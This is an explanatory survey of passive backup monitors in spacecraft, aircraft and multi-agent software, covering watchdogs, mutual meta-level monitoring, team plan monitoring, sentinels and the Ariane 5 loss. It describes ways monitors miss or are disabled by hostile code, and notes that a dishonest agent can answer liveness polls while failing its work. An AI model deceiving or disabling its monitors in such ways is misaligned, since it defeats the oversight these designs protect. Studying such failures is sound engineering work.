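# Primary agents and passive backup monitors in autonomous systems

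## What a passive monitor is and which faults it can see

Many autonomous systems contain one computer that does the work and a second that only watches it. Spacecraft, airliners and cars use such pairs, and programmers now also build them from software agents. Designers add the monitor because electronics fail, software contains mistakes, and a person may be too far away or too slow to step in.

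The *actor* is the computer or agent whose outputs control the system. A *monitor* observes the actor and leaves the controls alone as long as the actor appears healthy. The monitor may compute continuously during that time, and is passive only in the sense that none of its results reach the motors or valves. A monitor or standby unit that can also take over the actor's job is a *backup*, and the actor it backs up is called the *primary*.

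*Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), a survey written for NASA, defines a monitor as something that observes a system and detects whether its behaviour is consistent with a specification. In the simplest layout it describes, the monitor sits on the data bus, the shared line over which the computers exchange messages. It receives traffic like any other unit and stays silent unless it detects a catastrophic fault. This layout needs very little extra hardware, but the monitor can observe only what passes over the bus. It will therefore miss a computer whose internal state is damaged if the messages it sends look normal.

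Designers must decide separately what happens after the monitor detects a fault. The monitor may only raise an alarm, which helps if somebody can respond in time. It may trigger a *safe action*, such as braking, backing away or switching to a simpler controller. Or it may take over the work. Which response is enough depends on what happens when the actor's function is lost. Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, work through a car headlamp system in which a camera dips the beam for oncoming traffic. If the camera fails, the driver may be left with low beam on an empty road, so they let the camera *fail silent*, meaning that it shuts down and sends no wrong signals. If the unit that switches the lamps on fails, the car can be left dark at night. They therefore require that unit to *fail operational* after a first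 fault, meaning that its function continues at the same level of safety, and to *fail safe* after a second, meaning that it moves to a safe state. A monitor that can only switch things off is therefore enough for the camera, but the lamp controller needs a backup.

A backup needs an up-to-date copy of the actor's state. *Towards Autonomic Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Systems*, by Almeida, Briot and colleagues, compares two ways of supplying one. Under *active replication*, every copy processes every input. Under *passive replication*, one copy does the processing and sends its state to the others at intervals; if it fails, one of the others restarts from the last saved state. Active replication recovers quickly but uses more processor time than passive replication, which has the added overhead of managing the saved states. A *hot standby*, a backup that runs continuously on live data so that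 it can take over at once, belongs to active replication, even though it is passive in the sense that it controls nothing.

In a simulated air traffic control task with random failures, Almeida and colleagues placed replicas according to how critical each agent's coming actions were. They preserved about 80% of the value of a failure-free run, with a processor-time overhead of under 4%. Every failure in the simulation was a crash, in which an agent stopped, so the experiment did not cover cases where a replica repeats the original's bad reasoning. They acknowledge in a footnote that software replication deals mostly with processor and network faults and leaves design faults aside.

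### Why an actor can miss its own faults

Carefully written programs test their own results, but the tests share a processor, a memory and a set of assumptions with the calculations they check.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the field's standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, such as a broken diode or a wrong line of code. An *error* is the part of the system's state that has gone wrong as a result. A *failure* occurs when the system's service departs from correct service. Faults can lie dormant for years, and many errors never cause a failure. A monitor detects errors and failures, and somebody has to infer the fault from them.

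A fault can go undetected by self-checking if it stops the checking code. For example, a program stuck in an endless loop never reaches the code that would detect the loop. A fault may also corrupt the data that the check uses. If a controller compares each steering command with a stored limit and a memory fault changes that limit, the comparison still runs correctly but can let a dangerous command through.

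In the third route, which is harder to close, the check may rest on the same wrong assumption as the calculation. Goodloe and Pike describe a case from 1 August 2005, when a Boeing 777 operating as Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 left Perth for Kuala Lumpur. The unit that supplied its flight computers with motion data contained six accelerometers and software to detect and exclude bad ones. Accelerometer 5 had failed in June 2001 but continued to produce high readings. The maintenance computer recorded the failure, but the unit did not consult that record at start-up, so the failure dropped off the unit's current list each time someone cycled the power. When accelerometer 6 failed in flight, that was the only failure on the list, and the software went back to using accelerometer 5. About a second later the aircraft pitched up and began to climb, and its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots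 before the pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose.

Nobody was hurt. The unit had spare sensors and four processor modules, but the mistake was in the software that managed its faults. More processors running the same program would also have selected accelerometer 5.

Such a mistake in the specification, algorithm or code, present in every copy, is a *design fault*. It can cause a *common-mode failure*, in which two or more units fail from the same cause, but not every design fault does. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish *solid* faults, which the same input reproduces every time, from *elusive* ones, which depend on rare combinations of timing, load and internal state. They say that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive. Identical units have proved adequate against elusive faults when the system returns to an earlier saved state and tries again,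 but they are no use against solid faults.

### What each detector can see

The crudest detectors check for a missing signal. A *heartbeat* is a periodic signal that a component is still running, and its absence indicates a fault. A *watchdog timer* is a hardware version that restarts the processor if software fails to reset the timer at regular intervals. Sterritt, Gunning and colleagues, in *Exploring Autonomic Options in an Unified Fault Management Architecture through Reflex* (2004), call this recovery "particularly blunt, though effective". In the telephone network they studied, each technology's fault-management program sent heartbeats to a higher-level manager. If the heartbeats stopped, that manager could switch to a backup program while it investigated.

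A heartbeat gives almost no information about the quality of the work, since a controller can send every beat on time while steering into a wall. Sterritt and colleagues therefore proposed a *pulse*, a heartbeat that also carries a summary of health and a level of urgency, and that speeds up when conditions worsen. They compare it with NASA's beacon monitor, in which a spacecraft sends one of a few tones to indicate how urgently the ground should collect its data. A pulse is more informative than a plain heartbeat, but the sender compiles the health summary, so it omits any fault that the sender's own checks miss. The telephone managers partly avoided this problem because they mostly reported on the network beneath them, where a sudden surge in alarms was easy to count.

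A monitor has to follow a program's execution to catch one that runs but runs wrongly. The *watchdog processor*, a small, simple coprocessor beside the main one, was designed to do this. *Concurrent system-level error detection using a watchdog processor* (Mahmood, McCluskey and Ersoz, 1985) described one that executed assertions, statements that ought to be true of a healthy program, about the process on the main computer. It gave both general-purpose designs and special ones for equipment such as telephone switches and digital flight controllers. *The Watchdog Task* (Ersoz, Andrews and McCluskey, 1985) moved the idea into software, as a separate task that could run on the same processor as the program it checked. Sharing a processor is cheaper, but if that processor halts, the watchdog stops too.

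*Concurrent error detection using watchdog processors*, Mahmood and McCluskey's 1988 survey of this work, reports that a watchdog can detect a large number of errors by monitoring only the program's control flow and its use of memory. Control flow is the order in which the program executes its parts. Before the program runs, a tool can divide it into blocks and record which blocks may follow each one. During the run, the watchdog compares the actual sequence with this record. If a disturbance on the chip sends the processor from block 3 to block 17 when only blocks 4 and 5 may follow, the watchdog raises an error without needing information about what the program was calculating. Similarly, the memory check compares the data each part of the program accesses with the data it is permitted to access.

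The watchdog was attractive because it was economical. According to Mahmood and McCluskey, it takes less hardware than replication and, like replication, needs no prior list of the faults to expect. However, its record of lawful sequences comes from the program itself. If the programmer wrote the wrong formula, the processor executes it in the right order and the watchdog detects no error. Assertions are better at catching such mistakes, provided that someone wrote them from the requirements and did not simply paraphrase the code.

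Comparing two copies detects a much wider range of hardware errors, because any difference in output counts. Both units receive the same input, and a comparator checks that their outputs match. But if one unit gives 4 and the other 7, the comparison doesn't show which is right. The pair can then stop or use other evidence, such as a self-test that only one unit passes. Adding a third unit allows a majority vote.

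Even a vote can identify the wrong component as faulty. Goodloe and Pike report that before the launch of Space Shuttle mission STS-124, a diode failed in a unit that relayed sensor data to the shuttle's four general-purpose computers. Computer 4 received bad data, disagreed with the others, and was voted out of the group. Three seconds later the same thing happened to computer 2, and a later query to the failing unit led to the removal of computer 3. All three computers were working correctly, while the faulty relay unit stayed in service. The designers had probably assumed that units on a shared line would always receive the same value from it.

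Healthy units can also produce different outputs. Two clocks never match exactly, so two computers may sample a rising signal at slightly different times, one just before it crosses a threshold and the other just after. If the comparator then reports a fault, it has raised a *false alarm*, which is a warning or intervention when the actor was behaving safely. To reduce false alarms, designers usually allow small differences for a short time, but the comparator then also misses small or brief errors.

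The larger worry is that two copies with the same solid design fault will produce the same wrong number, and the comparator will pass it. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that tolerating such faults requires *design diversity*, which means deliberately making the units differ in code, team, algorithm, sensors or hardware to reduce common-mode failures. Diversity is a matter of degree, and an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that separately written programs can still fail together.

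A *plausibility check* tests only whether a value is possible. In the *monitor-actuator* design, one channel calculates the command and drives the machinery, while a separate channel checks the command or its effect and shuts the first channel off if the result is out of bounds. The second channel is a *specialist monitor*, built only to check safety. It has a smaller task and different code, and it cannot do the first channel's job. Because it does not repeat the first channel's calculation, it can catch a design fault that leads to an absurd result, even if no one foresaw the fault.

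A wrong value that is within bounds passes a plausibility check. Dantas and Nigam say that such checks detect about 95% of failures, but they take the figure from earlier design literature, so it is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measurement on any particular machine. How many failures a check detects depends heavily on which relationships between values it includes. At the start of the upset on Flight 124, the pilots' display indicated that the aircraft was approaching its overspeed limit and its stall speed at the same time. A rule that checks each warning separately might accept both, but one that compares them could have flagged the conflict.

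In the remaining case, every calculation is correct but the sensor data are wrong. A monitor that reads the same sensor as the actor gets the same wrong data, however different its code. To detect the fault, the monitor needs its own sensors, ideally of a kind that fails for other reasons. When the crew of Flight 124 could no longer rely on their instruments, they returned to Perth with help from ground radar, which does not depend on an aircraft's accelerometers. Separate sensors add expense, weight and power consumption, and they bring back the problem of the two chronometers, since the monitor's sensor may be the faulty one.

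### The monitor can fail too

Goodloe and Pike treat a monitor as one more process in the system, with its own clock, connections and faults, rather than as an outside observer with a view of the whole. A faulty monitor can become a "babbling monitor" that signals errors endlessly, and on a shared bus it can also crowd out messages from the computers it is supposed to protect.

They set four requirements. The monitor must not change what the system does unless the system violates its specification, and it must not make the system miss deadlines. The system must be at least as reliable with the monitor as without it. Adding the monitor should not force the builders to rewrite the code or repeat the whole safety approval. The reliability requirement allows a monitor to introduce some new failures if it prevents at least as many. Making the monitor much simpler than the actor helps, because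 it then has fewer places for design faults. A separate bus and separate hardware also help, but the hardware can cost nearly as much as the original system when every computer gets its own monitor.

The usual measure of a monitor's success is *coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that it detects in time. Avižienis and colleagues trace poor coverage either to mistakes in the detection mechanism or to faults in service that differ from the ones its designers assumed. Their examples of the second include common-mode failures in a system whose designers had assumed independent ones. A coverage figure therefore means little without knowing the mix of faults it is based on.

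### A copy or a specialist: an invented example

A small calculation shows how much the mix matters. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *s* be the share of an actor's dangerous failures that come from design faults, and suppose that hardware causes the rest. A copy of the actor, running beside it with a comparator, catches 99% of the hardware failures and none of the design faults. A specialist monitor catches 90% of the hardware failures and 80% of the design faults. The shares that they miss are:

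- copy: 0.01(1 − *s*) + *s* = 0.01 + 0.99*s*
- specialist: 0.10(1 − *s*) + 0.20*s* = 0.10 + 0.10*s*

| Dangerous failures that come from design faults | Copy misses | Specialist misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 25% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 15.0% |

The two monitors miss equally many dangerous failures when 0.89*s* = 0.09, which gives *s* ≈ 0.101. Once design faults cause more than about 10% of dangerous failures, the specialist misses fewer. More generally, if *a* is the copy's lead on hardware failures (here 0.09) and *b* is the specialist's lead on design faults (here 0.80), the crossing point is *a*/(*a* + *b*). It is low here because both monitors detect hardware failures well, so the copy's lead on them is small.

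Both assumptions about design faults favour the specialist. If some design faults are elusive and show up in only one copy at a time, the copy will catch a few. If it catches 30% of design faults, the crossing point moves to about 15%. If the copy still catches none but the specialist catches only 20%, the crossing point moves to about 31%. Goodloe and Pike attribute all three of the aerospace failures they examine to systematic errors, and none to random hardware faults alone. They picked those cases to show why monitors are needed, so the cases can't be used to estimate *s* for real systems. Still, there is reason to expect *s* to be high in carefully built machines, because redundant hardware removes most of the random failures and design faults then make up a larger share of the rest.

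The example also ignores what happens after a detection. A copy can take over and keep the aircraft flying, provided that something other than the comparison has identified the failed unit. A specialist can usually only stop the actor or hand control to something simpler. The formulas also leave out detections that come too late and failures of the monitor itself.

Above all, they leave out false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the actor fails dangerously 100 times in a million hours and that a quarter of these failures come from design faults. The specialist then misses about 13 fewer failures than the copy. If it also raises a false alarm once every thousand hours, and the copy raises none, it intervenes needlessly 1,000 times in the million hours, or about 75 times for each extra failure it catches. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that pauses for a second,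 but it may not be for a car that brakes hard on a motorway. If more than about one false stop in 75 led to harm as bad as a missed failure, the specialist would make the car more dangerous than the copy would, despite its better coverage.

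## Two software agents that watch each other

A monitor can fail like any other component, so something ought to watch the monitor. This problem came up in computer security in the 1990s, because an intruder has every reason to disable the monitor first. Security programs modelled on the immune system learned what normal activity looked like, labelled it "self", and looked for departures from it, but their definition of "self" did not include the detector. Catriona Kennedy, then at the Technical University of Dresden, pointed out in *Evolution of self-definition* (1998) that a virus could therefore disable the detector without being noticed. Kennedy proposed a network in which each agent monitors and protects some of the others, and they do the same for it.

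She later developed the idea at the University of Birmingham with Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher. They applied it to autonomous machines that have to find and repair damage to themselves without outside help.

### How mutual monitoring avoids a regress

*Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) divides an agent into two levels. The *object level* perceives the world, plans and acts. The *meta-level* monitors the object level through a record of its activity, and can change its parts when something goes wrong. The object level relies on a model of the world, and the meta-level relies on a model of how the object level normally behaves.

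A single meta-level leaves the agent vulnerable in two ways. An attack or a bug may change the meta-level's code or stop it from running. Or the code may be intact but rely on a wrong or incomplete model, so that the meta-level misjudges what it observes. The meta-level cannot use that same model to determine whether the model is wrong. A third level could check the second, but its own model might also be wrong, and every further level would have the same problem.

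Kennedy's solution is to put two meta-levels side by side and have each monitor the other. This gives each an independent check, and neither is at the top. The two have to run at the same time, because if one program ran the object level, then the first meta-level, then the second, a failed object level might never hand over control and the meta-levels would never run. Kennedy expects both to monitor continuously but take turns making repairs, because simultaneous repairs could interfere with each other.

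When agents A and B monitor each other, their protection depends on their meta-levels not failing at the same time. If something damages A's meta-level, only B can detect this, and B has no working monitor of its own until it has repaired the damage. The two meta-levels may well fail together if they are copies of one program, open to the same attack. Kennedy accepts that some gaps in coverage will exist in practice, and requires protection only for the parts essential to the agent's survival.

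The two meta-levels can share one object level, or each can have its own. In the simplest version with two object levels, the primary controls the machine's actions and the backup takes over if the primary fails. Kennedy calls this the classic fault-tolerance architecture, and adds to it by having each meta-level check the other. In an ordinary standby arrangement, a backup may break down without the operators noticing until they need it. Here the primary could detect the breakdown earlier because it also monitors the backup.

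### The Treasure experiment

Kennedy and Sloman tested the architecture in a small virtual world called Treasure, where an autonomous vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and returns regularly to recharge. The treasure gradually loses value, and the system "dies" if the total falls below a minimum, so the vehicle can't stay safe by standing still.

The researchers injected faults into the software that controlled the vehicle. One kind affected perception, so the agent did not detect a nearby ditch. Others affected the components that detected failures and recovered from them.

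Each agent consisted of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", grouped into modules for sensing, perception, reasoning, action and self-monitoring. Detection was possible because an agent could read a trace of the rules that had fired recently. During a training period in a protected environment, the meta-level learned which patterns of firing went with which activities, and in normal operation it compared the current trace with those patterns. Unlike a watchdog processor's record, which comes from the program itself, the patterns came from observation, so they included only what had happened to occur in training. Kennedy traces this training method to *Acquiring a Self-Model to Enable Autonomous Recovery from Faults and Intrusions* (2002), an earlier paper she wrote with Sloman.

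An unfamiliar trace was weak evidence of damage, since the vehicle might only have met a situation that its training had left out. The meta-level therefore diagnosed a failure only if the trace was abnormal and the state of the outside world was also getting unexpectedly worse. It then replaced the suspect rules with a trusted backup copy.

This double condition should reduce false alarms, because harmless novelty no longer triggers a repair. It helps less when the novelty is dangerous. Unfamiliar ground can make unusual rules fire and the vehicle perform badly even when every component is intact, and a trusted copy of the same rules will then do no better. The condition also misses faults that have not yet harmed the vehicle's performance, so a damaged rule may not be repaired until after the vehicle has driven off the road.

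Mutual monitoring also required each meta-level to learn what the other's activity looked like, including its activity during an emergency. Kennedy describes three phases of training and use.

In phase 1, nobody attacked the system. Both meta-levels learned the normal behaviour of the object level while it handled familiar situations.

In phase 2, attacks were allowed only on the object level. While A detected and repaired the failure, B recorded which of A's rules fired and added this to its model of A. The meta-levels then swapped roles. Without this phase, B would have observed A only when there were no attacks, and A's first real repair would not have matched any pattern in B's model.

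Phase 3 was normal operation, with no restriction on attacks. If something damaged A's meta-level, B could now detect the difference from what it had recorded in phase 2 and repair the damage.

In phase 2 each meta-level repaired an object level, but in phase 3 it might have to repair another meta-level, which training did not cover. Kennedy assumes that the two kinds of repair produce roughly the same trace, and considers this reasonable because both use the same rules.

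Kennedy and Sloman (2003), in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, report that the system can recover from certain kinds of hostile code that make it take wrong decisions, even when some of its self-monitoring components are also disabled. A single meta-level could not have guaranteed this. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often. In a later summary, Kennedy calls the program a proof of concept and gives no detection rate or count of false alarms. The same people also designed the monitors and chose the faults.

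All the faults also damaged an agent that had been healthy during training. If the perception rules had been poor at detecting ditches from the start, training would have recorded the resulting traces as normal, and the trusted copy would have contained the same bad rules. The experiment therefore provides evidence about damage and intrusion but not about design faults.

### What a copy can and cannot question

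In Treasure the two object levels were identical copies. Each meta-level could inspect and modify the other meta-level but had no direct access to the other agent's object level. Copying was practical because a meta-level can use the same rules to check an object level and another meta-level, so the designer can make the meta-levels monitor each other with little new code. Copying also keeps the meta-levels simple, which they must be if another program is to learn their normal behaviour.

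A copy is enough to detect changes in the other instance. If hostile code has altered A's rules, B still has the unaltered version and a record of that version's behavior. But B cannot detect a mistake that it shares with A.

Kennedy gives the example of a robot that tries to lift a tea cup that is stuck to the table. According to the robot's model of the world, tea cups are light and easy to lift. The robot's knowledge is inadequate for the situation, though nothing in the robot is broken. A meta-level can detect the failed prediction, and the robot can then examine the cup or the table to learn more. The problem is harder when a meta-level is wrong about what the object level needs to know. Kennedy argues that a second meta-level can question the first one's knowledge only if it has a different kind of model, because with the same knowledge and methods it would have no grounds for doubt.

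Kennedy suggests two ways to make the meta-levels differ. Both could describe the object level in the same terms but use different algorithms to evaluate it. Or they could monitor different things. One might follow the pattern of rule firing, as in Treasure, while the other takes a series of snapshots of short-term memory. The first could then be used to examine why the robot chose an action, and the second to examine how its beliefs and goals had changed over time. Kennedy expects the three-phase training to work for both, with different details, but this is a proposal that the Treasure program did not demonstrate.

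Even this falls short of full design diversity. If both models come from observing the same system in the same protected environment, both will miss whatever that environment left out. The second meta-level would be better at catching faults in the first one's methods than mistakes in their shared training.

### Disagreement, voting and cost

Monitors that differ will sometimes disagree. One may trace a wrong result to step S of the reasoning, while the other finds S correct and traces the fault to step U. Since the monitoring is mutual, each may also report the other as faulty. The two agents could then keep undoing each other's repairs.

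Kennedy's first remedy is to let whichever meta-level reaches a decision first announce it and block the others. The others cannot evaluate the repair until it has made some progress, so they have no basis for reversing it immediately. They can still interrupt a meta-level that holds a resource without making progress, which prevents deadlock. Slower oscillation, which Kennedy compares to human indecision, remains possible.

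However, the rule favours the monitor that decides first, even if it is wrong. If an intruder has put hostile code into a meta-level, that code can announce a decision first and do its damage while the healthy monitor waits. Because of this danger, Kennedy turns to majority voting, which designers also used among identical flight computers. With three meta-levels, two can outvote the third and stop it from acting.

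In her 2003 doctoral thesis, Kennedy extended the training to three meta-levels, each monitoring the other two, which raised the number of monitoring relationships from two to six. Training became more complicated because voting was now part of normal behaviour. The meta-levels had to simulate voting during training so that each could learn what its partners' traces looked like while they voted. This worked in the restricted artificial world, but Kennedy describes it as a significant challenge for large real systems, where training would have to happen in parallel instead of one step at a time.

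If each of *n* meta-levels monitors all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) monitoring connections, so ten meta-levels would have 90. Kennedy therefore recommends keeping only the useful connections and disabling a connection if enough meta-levels agree that it has been unproductive or harmful.

She identifies two drawbacks of this approach. Monitoring, reasoning, communication and coordination take processing time, and the approach can interfere with the task, including through wrong interventions that do harm. She hopes that the system could tune itself to reduce these drawbacks, but does not measure either one.

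### Teammates whose plans do not fit together

Gal Kaminka and Milind Tambe, at the University of Southern California, took a different approach to mutual monitoring. Each agent in their teams had its own job and could observe what its teammates did, but had no access to their internal rules. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* examines how much one agent needs to know about the others to detect that something has gone wrong. Kaminka and Tambe had presented a first version of the approach in *What is Wrong With Us?*, a 1998 conference paper.

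Their main test used software pilots in ModSAF, a simulated battlefield. A scout and two attack helicopters were to fly to a certain point, where the attackers would land and wait while the scout flew ahead to find the enemy. In one run a sensor failed, so one attacker did not detect the point and kept flying after the scout. In another, the scout found the enemy and radioed for the attackers to join it, but one of them never received the message and stayed behind indefinitely.

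Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from this simulation and from simulated football. The agents had not detected their own mistake in any of them. People watching the screen usually spotted the trouble quickly. They did not know about the broken sensor, but they could see that if one attacker had landed, the other should not still be flying. Constant radio reports would have been impractical because they would have taken too much communication in a hostile setting, and in some of the cases the radio had failed.

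*Socially attentive monitoring* automates what the human observers did. The monitoring agent has a library of the team's plans. It observes each teammate's movements, lists the plans that fit them, and checks whether everyone could be following the same team plan. This is difficult because the same behaviour can fit more than one plan. An attacker that lands may be waiting for the scout or obeying an order from headquarters to halt. A scout flying forward may still be on its way to the meeting point or may have passed it.

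To choose among the possibilities, Kaminka and Tambe define the *coherence* of an interpretation as the number of agents divided by the number of different plans it assigns to them. An interpretation that assigns all three helicopters the same plan has a coherence of 3. Two plans give 3/2, and three give 1. An optimistic monitor selects the most coherent interpretation that fits what it sees, on the grounds that teammates are trying to cooperate and usually succeed. A pessimistic monitor selects the least coherent one that fits.

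They then worked through all eight combinations of agents that could miss the meeting point. In six, the helicopters end up following different plans, and in the other two they all follow the same plan.

| Monitoring agent | Rule | Disagreements detected (of 6) | Agreements wrongly flagged (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Optimistic | 4 | 0 |
| Attacker | Pessimistic | 6 | 2 |
| Scout | Optimistic | 6 | 0 |

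The optimistic attacker missed both cases in which the two attackers agreed and only the scout was following a different plan. The scout's forward flight fitted either plan, so the optimistic attacker assumed agreement. The pessimistic attacker missed nothing, but it raised an alarm in all eight cases, which makes the alarm useless without a further check.

These figures describe an exhaustive set of small scenarios, not a frequency in service, but Kaminka and Tambe also prove that the pattern is general. If a teammate's true plan is always on the monitor's list, an optimistic monitor never raises a false alarm and a pessimistic one never misses a disagreement. No fixed rule based on coherence alone can guarantee both. In the proof, a teammate's behaviour looks the same under two plans, and the monitoring agent itself follows the first. The monitoring agent gets the same list of interpretations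 whichever plan the teammate is following, so a fixed rule must return the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

A single monitor can reduce errors by applying both rules. Any disagreement that the optimistic rule detects is real, and there is none if even the pessimistic rule finds nothing. If only the pessimistic rule detects a disagreement, the agent has to ask, for instance by radio. With both rules, only four of the eight cases needed checking, instead of all eight.

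Placing the monitor better helped more than making its rule more elaborate. The scout used the simple optimistic rule and detected all six disagreements, because an attacker flies under one plan and lands under the other. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent whose behaviour differs visibly between two plans a *key agent* for that pair. They prove that if every pair of team plans has a key agent, and all members watch the key agents, then at least one member will detect any disagreement and none will raise a false alarm. This holds even though each agent considers only one interpretation, which may be wrong. In a test with the broken radio, the scout wrongly concluded that the two silent attackers had received an order to halt, when they were still waiting for its message. It still correctly detected that they were not following its own plan.

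The guarantee holds only if all team members can observe the key agents, which they may not be able to do in a real formation. Also, if two agents follow different plans that look alike from outside, each will believe they are following the same plan. Kaminka and Tambe suggest that designers search the plans in advance for points where this could happen and require a radio call there.

An agent can also use a teammate to detect a fault in itself. The attacker that had missed the meeting point could see the other attacker land. In the plan library, landing to wait requires having reached the point. The monitoring program could therefore infer that the teammate believed they had reached it, and find that this contradicted the agent's own record. The agent could then adopt the teammate's information and land too. This works because the teammate had its own sensor, which had not failed.

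Agents with the same role can serve almost as copies of each other. In another run, a helicopter misread its mission statement and hovered over the base while the others left. The agents didn't disagree about the team plan, so the usual test detected nothing, but comparing the helicopter with a teammate in the same role did reveal the difference. Kaminka and Tambe warn that this comparison is less reliable, because two such agents can differ without a failure, and what counts as similar depends on the task.

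The method can miss a failure that all the agents share, which is not apparent from the table. In one of the two cases of "agreement", all three helicopters had missed the meeting point and were flying on together in the wrong state. The optimistic monitor reported nothing, which was correct by Kaminka and Tambe's definition because teamwork had not broken down, but it counts as a missed failure under the definition of coverage. The pessimistic attacker raised an alarm, but only because it raised one every time. Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge that not every failure is a failure of the relationship between agents. In their preliminary count, somewhat more than 30% of reported failures involved a relationship failure. To detect the rest, a monitor needs information about the goal or the outside world, such as an independent measurement of the helicopters' position.

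### Sentinels outside the group

Designers of the same period also tried moving all monitoring from the working agents to external agents called *sentinels*. A sentinel, which would be called a specialist monitor in the terms used for machines, watches the messages between other agents and queries those agents when necessary, but does none of their work.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Dellarocas and Klein, 2000) compares two ways to build an agent society. "Survivalist" agents contain their own code for handling problems. "Citizen" agents follow simple, optimistic rules and leave problems to a shared service, as people leave them to the police and the courts. When an agent registers, the service looks up the known ways that agent's type of work can fail and creates sentinels to detect them. If a sentinel detects a symptom,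 the service looks for the cause and intervenes, for example by cancelling a task or shutting down an agent.

The experiment used the Contract Net, a widely used scheme in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the winner may subcontract parts of it. One top-level task could occupy up to 15 agents in a tree of four levels. When a survivalist agent near the bottom died, the agent that had hired it waited until the deadline and then advertised the task again. By then its own work was late, so the agent above it also gave up and readvertised, and the delay could spread to the top. The sentinel service polled each hired agent to check that it was alive. When one died, the service notified the agent directly above it, removed the dead agent from the directory, and tried to find a new customer for any subtasks already under way.

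Dellarocas and Klein report that sentinels handled faults substantially better than the standard method of waiting and retrying, and that the working agents could be simpler. Unlike any single worker, a sentinel could track which agents were working for which others across the whole tree, and it had recognised authority to shut down another agent.

The experiment covered only agent death, however, which a poll can detect with no knowledge of the agents' work. A dishonest agent that is still running will also answer that it is alive. Dellarocas and Klein propose handling such agents by recording whether each one delivers the promised quality on time, which requires some way to judge quality. Kennedy's original objection also still applies, because the service stands above the agents it protects. If an intruder disables it, the agents no longer have the code that would have let them manage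 alone.

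## Identical backups that shared the fault: Ariane 5 and Qantas Flight 72

The sentinels that Dellarocas and Klein built could detect a failed worker and arrange for its work to continue, but this only helps if the replacement does not fail for the same reason. In rockets and airliners, the replacement is often an identical unit, which works well when a part breaks. In two well-documented accidents, however, spare units were available but all shared a design mistake.

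### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency set up an independent inquiry led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) describes the rocket's flight control system as a standard design. An inertial reference unit used laser gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's movement and its attitude, the direction it pointed. The unit sent the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the nozzles of the main engine and the two boosters. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other on hot standby. If the main computer detected that the active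 unit had failed, it would immediately switch to the standby, provided the standby was working.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4 and included a function that Ariane 5 did not need. Before launch, an inertial unit has to align itself, using gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find north. This takes 45 minutes or more. On Ariane 4, the alignment function continued for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that controllers could halt the countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a full realignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the feature for commonality with Ariane 4, and it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight. Its results were meaningless after liftoff because the calculation assumed that the rocket was standing still.

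One of these results was the *horizontal bias*, an indicator of the alignment's precision that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always stayed below this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about ten seconds before the alignment function was due to stop. The conversion then raised an *exception*, a signal that the processor cannot carry out an instruction.

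The rocket was lost within about three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the standby unit raised the exception and shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, the active unit did the same.
3. The main computer could not switch to the standby, which had already stopped.
4. The active unit had put a diagnostic bit pattern on the data bus as it failed. The main computer read this pattern as flight data.
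5. To correct a deviation that had not occurred, the main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The standby failed first, but the order made little difference. If the active unit had failed first, the main computer would have switched to a unit that was about to process the same excessive value.

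### The rule that shut both units down

The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause this kind of error and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80% and because they believed these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about the horizontal bias. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

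The failed conversion destroyed the rocket only because of the rule for handling exceptions, since nothing in flight depended on the horizontal bias. After any exception, the unit had to report a failure on the data bus, store the circumstances in memory and stop its processor. It could not restart in flight because the attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

Lions traces this rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. The rule makes sense if every exception comes from a broken part, because the other unit's parts are almost certainly intact and a unit that stops cannot go on sending wrong measurements. But when the exception comes from the program, the other unit raises it too, because it runs the same program on nearly the same measurements. Under the rule, both units therefore shut down, though Lions calls them "two still healthy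 critical units of equipment".

Better monitoring by the main computer would not have saved the rocket. A plausibility check could have rejected the diagnostic pattern, because read as attitude data it implied a larger change than a rocket can make in one data cycle. But the main computer would still have had no source of correct attitude data, and Lions considers the loss of the mission inevitable once both units had stopped. A rocket in flight has no safe state to fall back on, so the attitude measurements had to continue.

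Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory into a real unit while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The project first planned to include real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

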